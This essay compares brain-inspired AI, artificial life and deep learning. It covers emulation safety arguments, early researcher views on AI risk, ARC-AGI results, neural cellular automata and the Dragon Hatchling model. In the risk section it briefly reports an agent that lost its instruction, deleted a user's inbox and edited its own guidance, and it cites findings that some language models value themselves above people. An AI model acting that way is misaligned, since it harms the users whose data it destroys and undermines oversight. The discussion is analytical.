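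The curve illustrates an argument, not data, since nobody has built an AGI of any of the three kinds, but later developments bear on its premises. Eth treats designed AGI as an extension of machine learning and assumes that it would be relatively tidy. Today's language models come from that line of research, and their internal workings are messy. He also thought it would be extremely hard to explain values such as fairness to a designed machine. Language models learned to discuss fairness from text, without anyone defining it for them, although understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it.

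His case for emulation depends on the quality of the copy. Eth argues that a brain tolerates small errors, and so might an emulation. But the fly models described earlier leave out hunger and arousal entirely, which is more than a small error. If Byrnes is right that compassion depends on the hypothalamus and brainstem, an emulation that copied the cortex well but those regions poorly might be intelligent but lack compassion. It would then have the weakness that Bostrom attributes to loosely brain-based AGI.

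The low point of the curve is doubtful for a related reason. Two machines could be equally similar to the brain overall even if one reproduced its social drives and the other only its ability to learn. Their safety might be very different, so we can't judge a machine's safety from a single measure of similarity.

Eth also expects people to choose especially ethical volunteers for emulation, at least at first, though he acknowledges Hanson's argument that employers would mostly copy the workers who earned them the most. Emulations would also have to run extremely fast to help as Eth hopes. To run 1,000 times faster than real time, the 2025 mouse-cortex simulation would have to run about 32,000 times faster than it did, and a human brain is far larger.

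Eth recognizes that research into emulation could also lead to loosely brain-based AGI before it leads to an emulation. He recommends work on nanoscale probes that record activity inside living neurons, because he thinks emulation needs them more than loosely brain-based AGI does. But the probes would also help researchers discover the brain's general principles, which might be all that the builders of such an AGI need.

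### What researchers feared in 2011 and 2012

In 2011 and 2012, a blogger emailed questions about AI risk to researchers, several of whom worked on evolution, connectionism or complex systems. The sample includes only those who replied, and readers complained at the time that some questions were leading. The answers are better evidence of the researchers' attitudes than of the size of the risk.

Peter Bentley doubted that anyone could design a human-like brain without repeating its evolutionary history. He said there was "no danger from clever AI" and expected any intelligent machine to be friendly. He feared only AI so stupid that it killed people by accident. The examples in Lehman and colleagues' collection, which Bentley later co-authored, fit that fear quite well, as does the OpenClaw agent that lost its instruction. But that agent could do damage only because it was capable enough to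 operate an email account, and a more capable one could do more damage after the same lapse.

Some evidence also goes against his belief that intelligence brings friendliness. Minai cites a study by Mazeika and colleagues, which found that language models developed more coherent values as they grew larger, and that some models valued themselves above people. The study measured preferences elicited from the models, which may not match how the models would act.

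Michael Dyer, who used both connectionist and evolutionary methods, thought that robots not built for war were probably not very dangerous unless they could copy themselves. He argued that people could shut down a robot factory as long as they controlled its energy and materials, so the serious danger would come from robots that could build and supply new factories. He also expected that if robots redesigned themselves, they would remove any laws meant to protect humans.

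Software doesn't need a factory to copy itself. The self-copying programs that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found in their digital soup needed only a running computer, although they posed no danger. Dyer's advice to keep control of energy and materials still applies to the computers that run such software. The OpenClaw agent that edited its own guidance is a small example of the redesign he feared, but there is no sign that it was trying to escape a rule.

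Richard Loosemore called safety research "absolutely essential" but "not a difficult task at all". He thought that anyone who built an AI with unstable motives would fail to make it intelligent enough to be dangerous. However, today's language models can operate people's accounts and write software, even though nobody can prove what they will pursue. Loosemore could reply that they are not yet generally intelligent. But his confidence is also in tension with his own argument about complex systems. If nobody can derive a mind's abilities from its parts, it is hard to see why its motives should be easy to establish.

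Laurent Orseau, who worked on the theory of AGI, doubted that anyone could prove a machine friendly. He suggested aiming for a very small probability of unfriendly behaviour, though he wasn't sure that was possible either. His suggestion anticipated Minai's "almost always" and the *ε* that Sheth and colleagues use.

Monica Anderson, the founder of an AI company, considered the research "not very important" and put the chance of extinction at 0.00%. She argued that radical self-modification requires understanding how understanding works, which is rare even among people. But evolution has repeatedly improved organisms without that understanding.

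Anderson also said that any intelligence must be fallible, so people could always unplug it eventually, with help from copies of the previous year's best AI. The OpenClaw user's difficulty shows that people may not manage this in time to prevent damage, though a deleted inbox is far less serious than extinction. Anderson's plan also assumes that the older copies would side with people, which depends on someone having solved the problem she thought unimportant.

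## Did deep learning fulfil this idea or replace it?

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produced today's language models. In one respect, these models are what supporters of brain-like simulation hoped for. A language model consists of a huge number of simple units working in parallel. Most units add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a fixed function, much as a norn's neurons do. Together, the units can translate languages and write programs, although nobody wrote rules for either task. These abilities are emergent in the same sense as the ants' preference for the short path.

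In most other respects a language model is very different from a simulated creature:

| | Norn | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 5,000 connections | up to hundreds of billions of weights or more |
| Learns from | the effects of its own actions | mostly text that people wrote |
| Learning signal | reward for meeting its needs | error in predicting the next token |
| After training | has no separate training, and learns until it dies | weights normally stay fixed |
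| When left alone | gets hungry and looks for food | computes nothing |
| Body | simulated, with a chemistry | none, unless a developer connects it to one |

### A correction for every weight

Hebb's rule changes a connection according to the two units that it joins. Deep learning uses backpropagation, which changes each weight according to its effect on an error at the network's output. Suppose an input *x* passes through two weights in turn, so that the output is *y = w₂w₁x*. If the error is half the square of the difference between *y* and a target *T*, the changes are

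*Δw₁ = −η(y − T)w₂x*

*Δw₂ = −η(y − T)w₁x*

With *x* = 1, *w₁* = 0.5 and *w₂* = 2, the output is 1. If the target is 3 and the learning rate *η* is 0.1, *w₁* rises by 0.4 and *w₂* by 0.1. The output becomes 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89, closer to the target. Hebb's rule, applied to the sizes of the signals, would have increased *w₁* by 0.05 whatever the target was.

The change in *w₁* depends on *w₂*, a weight elsewhere in the network, and on a target that only the training program has. A norn's reward chemicals also reach its whole brain, but every connection receives the same signal, whereas backpropagation calculates a separate correction for each of billions of weights. It is hard to say whether this is unlike a brain, because neuroscientists don't yet know the brain's learning rule.

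The training text is just as important. Grand decided that his creatures would have a "food" neuron, whereas a language model learns its categories from text by millions of writers, along with much of what they knew. PolyWorld's creatures had to discover everything themselves, in a world that offered little to learn. The success of language models is therefore weak evidence that larger brains would have made those creatures clever.

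A language model also stays dormant until a program calls it, as *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) points out. Its internal state depends entirely on the contents of its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose team at Google found self-copying programs in a digital soup, told MIT's Poggio Lab that the window can serve as a state because everything the model writes goes back into it. But he said that a long window is no substitute for long-term memory. If a user changes the plan several times, the model may perform badly because the old instructions are still in the window.

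### What language models can now do

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes the ARC-AGI series of tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second and apply the same change to a new grid. In July 2026 the foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

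ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newer model had scored 62.7% by 3 September, at a cost of about $26,000. The test software let the model carry forward notes it had chosen to keep, which partly makes up for its lack of long-term memory.

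The earlier failures were partly a result of learning from human culture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Opus 4.7 noticed that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. A norn wouldn't be misled by memories of *Breakout*, but it couldn't have formed a theory of the game either.

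### Agüera y Arcas and Grand on ChatGPT

Agüera y Arcas thinks that present models already have general intelligence, since they are better than most people at many things. In 2015, when his team was predicting the next word for a phone keyboard, he assumed that general intelligence would need some special structure. In 2021 he tried LaMDA, a Google language model. It could write a short working function that was not in its training data, explain a joke, and apply a concept that the user had just defined. He concluded that further progress was mostly a matter of scale.

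Agüera y Arcas also explained why prediction should produce intelligence in an interview, Cashin-Garbutt's *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (2025). Von Neumann's self-copying machine follows instructions on a tape, as a computer does, and Agüera y Arcas takes this to show that anything that reproduces must compute. He told the Poggio Lab that the copiers in his digital soup appeared even without random mutation. In his account, once copiers live among other copiers, those that can predict what will happen next have an advantage, so intelligence comes along with life. He isn't sure the two are different. Because language models also learn to predict, he sees no fundamental difference between them and us.

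Parts of this theory are doubtful. In 1984 Langton designed a small loop that copies itself in a cellular automaton but can't carry out general computation. The theory is more plausible for self-copying systems that can also keep evolving, which Langton's loop can't. Agüera y Arcas also describes intelligence as the ability to predict and influence one's own future. A model that only completes text can predict text but hardly influences its own future, so an agent that acts on its predictions fits this description better. However, his claim that the models have general intelligence rests mainly on what they can do, so it could be true even if his theory of life is wrong.

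Grand takes the opposite view on Phantasia. He asked ChatGPT what a brain does, and it replied that the brain is the command centre of the body. He thinks it was basically copying the thousands of people who have said the same thing. He adds that it has never seen a brain and doesn't have one, and that if we look inside it we will find "nobody home".

That phrase is an odd choice for Grand, because he accepts Dennett's argument that there is no little person inside a human head either. If neither a person nor ChatGPT has such an occupant, he needs another test to tell them apart. His earlier work suggests testing whether a system's behaviour comes from its own needs and its own past. ChatGPT fails that test, because it has never been hungry and most of its knowledge comes from other people's lives.

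The claim that ChatGPT copies is much weaker. Copying would not explain a score of 62.7% on unfamiliar games, or the effect of swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a Claude model. But neither result shows that a model experiences anything. If "nobody home" means that ChatGPT isn't conscious, Grand could be right however well language models perform.

Grand also complains that AI researchers expect a single answer to intelligence. At an early AGI workshop, many people seemed to favour Bayesian statistics, while others proposed holography or evolution. A brain also has to control breathing, temperature, balance and hunger, and he doubts that it does all this the same way. Language models are evidence against his view for intellectual tasks, because training on one kind of prediction gave them a wide range of skills. They provide little evidence about regulating a body, which an AGI might never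 have to do.

### Neural cellular automata

Some researchers still use local rules, as artificial life does, but find them with deep learning. The best-known example is the cellular automaton that Mordvintsev and colleagues trained in 2020 to grow a picture of a lizard. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give the cell's colour and opacity, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning, so training can turn them into signals between cells.

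At each step, a cell senses its own 16 numbers and how each of them changes across its neighbourhood, horizontally and vertically. This gives 48 inputs. A neural network with about 8,000 weights, the same in every cell, converts them into changes:

*new state of a cell = old state + f(48 inputs)*

Each cell skips about half of its updates at random, so the pattern can't depend on a common clock, which Hopfield thought brains lacked. When the automaton runs, each cell uses only local information, but learning isn't local because the training program has access to the whole picture.

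Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) applied neural cellular automata to ARC-AGI-1 in *ARC-NCA*. For each puzzle, they trained an automaton from scratch on the two or three worked examples, then used it to transform the test grid. They tried the standard design and several versions of a second design, in which cells also have private memories. One part of the second design learns basic patterns, and another learns when and where to use them.

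In one puzzle, the task is to join coloured dots that share a row or column. The automaton grows lines outwards from the dots. Some overshoot, and the cells then remove the parts that run to the edge of the grid. In another case, an automaton reached the right answer but then changed one cell to a wrong value before it settled, much as some of the early lizards fell apart.

Most of the experiments used only the 262 puzzles whose answer is the same size as the input. The standard design solved 10.7% of these, and the best of the other designs solved 12.9%. ARC allows two attempts, and the best pair of automata solved 15.3% between them. A larger automaton solved 16.1% by itself, and it did about as well when the researchers included all the puzzles.

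Guichard and colleagues compare this with 10.3% for the language model GPT-4.5, and report that their automata cost roughly a thousandth as much. But GPT-4.5 was tested on different, hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, explains that the organizers accept record scores only on hidden puzzles, to reduce the risk that a system has fitted itself to the test. The costs aren't comparable either, because Guichard's team counted only the electricity for their automata but used the published cost per task for GPT-4.5.

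Small conventional networks are a fairer comparison. CompressARC, a program with only 76,000 weights, solves 20% of the puzzles, according to ARC Prize's analysis of the 2025 results. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 75 million weights. It learned only from ARC puzzles and solved about 76% of the public set. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip.

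A faster version took 17 minutes and solved about 44%. The chip draws at most about 700 watts, so this run used at most about 0.2 kilowatt-hours for 400 puzzles, or half a watt-hour each. The automata used about one watt-hour per puzzle. Neural cellular automata can solve some puzzles that require abstraction, but there is no sign yet that they do it better or with less energy than ordinary deep learning.

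### The Dragon Hatchling

Pathway, a company in Palo Alto, has tried to combine the two traditions in a language model. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe it as a network of neurons that interact locally. Besides weights that stay fixed after training, it has connection strengths that change as it reads. The basic idea needs two rules for a connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*:

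*signal added to j = activity of i × strength of the connection*

*increase in strength = activity of i × activity of j*

The second is a form of Hebb's rule. Suppose *i* responds to "Anna" and *j* to "doctor", and the connection between them starts at zero. When the model processes a sentence saying that Anna is a doctor, with *i* at 1 and *j* at 0.5, the connection's strength rises to 0.5. When Anna's name comes up later and *i* reaches 0.8, the connection adds 0.4 to *j*. The model has in effect stored her job without changing the weights it learned in training.

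The version that Pathway trained is less local than this description suggests. Graphics chips (GPUs) are bad at sending separate messages along millions of irregular connections, so the researchers replaced the connections with a shared channel that they compare to radio. Every neuron adds its contribution to a single list of, typically, 256 numbers and reads that list through its own weights. A model with 32,768 neurons needs 768 weights per neuron, or about 25 million in total. A full table of connections between the neurons would have more than a billion entries.

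Kosowski and colleagues prove that the broadcasting version is equivalent to a special case of the wired one, except in where it rescales its signals. They trained it with ordinary backpropagation, so it learns from a global error as other language models do. The changing connections store only the current text. The researchers suggest that these connections could explain human thought over minutes, but they don't say how such memories would become permanent.

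In tests, the model predicted and translated text about as well as transformers similar to GPT-2, a design from 2019. Both kinds of model had the same training data and between 10 million and 1 billion weights. Only about 5% of the model's neurons were active at a time, and some individual connections grew stronger whenever a particular concept came up. Roughly matching GPT-2-style transformers is an achievement for such an unusual design, but modern language models are far larger and better.

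Outside tests have so far confirmed only part of this. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes using the public code to train a model with 25 million weights on 100 million bytes of text. After training, the model typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 24%, compared with 0.4% for guessing, and it produced fairly grammatical Polish. This shows that the code works, but no transformer was trained on the same text, so the experiment can't show whether the brain-like design helps.

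Pathway has also claimed 97.4% accuracy on very hard sudoku puzzles, on which it says leading language models score close to zero. Alex Knowledge Base's *The Dragon Hatchling*, an unsigned personal wiki, notes that this result came from the company's internal software and that the public code doesn't reproduce it.

In August 2026 Pathway announced that BDH-CQ, a version with 150 million weights, had solved 29.4% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $0.0007 each. Pathway says an independent evaluation of the finished system reproduced the score. The following month Cognizant reported its 76%, from a transformer half the size. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, Cognizant's run cost about three cents per puzzle, including training. Pathway's figure excludes training, so the two costs are not directly comparable, and its model may still be cheaper to run.

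An outside evaluation of a finished system can confirm its score but not the reason for it. Testing whether the changing connections matter would require removing them, or training an ordinary transformer on the same puzzles with the same amount of computation. According to the wiki, critics have asked for such tests.

### Societies of language-model agents

Another way to combine the traditions is to make each unit a whole language model. In Project Sid, the company Altera put 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. Each had a connection to ChatGPT, modules for functions such as memory and choosing actions, and a top-level controller. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* argues that a language model alone can relate words only to other words. But when one of these agents asks another for a pickaxe, both can connect the word to an object in their world.

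This gives the model some of the surroundings it lacked, though Minecraft is a very simple world. Agüera y Arcas also thinks language models had already learned a good deal about the physical world from text. The units are complex, so the project is more useful for studying what groups add. Agüera y Arcas expects them to add a lot, and considers collaboration among agents one of the biggest opportunities in AI.

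### Why people and money moved to deep learning

Deep learning suited existing hardware. GPUs, developed for video games, perform the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once, and training a transformer consists mostly of such arithmetic. The training program already has the whole text, so it can check the model's prediction at every position in a 1,000-token passage in one pass. A norn has to live through 1,000 moments in order, because what it sees next depends on what it has just done. Agüera y Arcas says there is nothing magical about the transformer and that other large networks work in much the same way. Its advantage was that it suited massively parallel training.

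Shared benchmarks made progress easy to see. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto entered ImageNet, a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Anyone could understand the difference, and other groups could try to beat the winning score, but artificial life had no comparable contest.

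Deep learning also offered fairly predictable returns on investment. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that, with enough data and training, the prediction error of a language model with *N* weights followed

*error ∝ N^(−0.076)*

Each tenfold increase in the number of weights reduced the error by about 16% over a very wide range of sizes. A company could train small models, fit a curve to their errors and use it to estimate the error of a large one. The curve didn't predict which new abilities a lower error would bring, but it gave investors a reason to expect improvement.

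Funding differs greatly even among small projects. Grand began his current work with crowdfunding, while Analytics India Magazine's *Pathway Claims 11x Lower AI Reasoning Costs With 150M-Parameter Model* (2026) gives Pathway's valuation as $500 million. Investors will evidently fund brain-inspired ideas if a company can use them in a language model and report a score. The research communities also grew more separate. Nisioti and colleagues noted in 2024 that the previous year's artificial life conference had only one paper on large language models.

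### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did not become dominant until the 2010s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for an experiment that included learning to recognize cats. Hooker cites a report from the following year in which researchers used two such cores and four GPUs for the same task.

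If a lack of suitable chips held deep learning back for decades, it might be holding brain-like simulation back now. The Dragon Hatchling is a small example of the pressure Hooker describes, because its designers started with separately wired neurons but trained the version that suited a GPU. Hardware also limits the mouse-cortex simulation, which would run too slowly to gather experience even if it could learn. Nobody therefore knows what such a network would do after a year of experience.

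However, some disappointments had causes other than bad luck. PolyWorld's plateau seems to have come from a world that didn't reward better brains, and a faster computer would only have reached that plateau sooner. Engineers have also built chips for spiking neurons. In 2018 the University of Manchester switched on SpiNNaker, a machine with a million processor cores designed to run large networks of these neurons in real time. It removed part of the hardware obstacle, but its users still had to decide what the neurons should learn and how.

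An idea can fall behind because few people work on it, as well as because it doesn't suit the available hardware. Neural cellular automata run well on GPUs, yet the faster of Cognizant's transformers solved far more puzzles with less electricity. But *ARC-NCA* was, as far as its authors knew, the first attempt to apply such automata to the full two-dimensional puzzles, whereas the transformer drew on years of work by thousands of people. A fairer test would give both methods the same training puzzles, the same computing budget and similar time for improvement.
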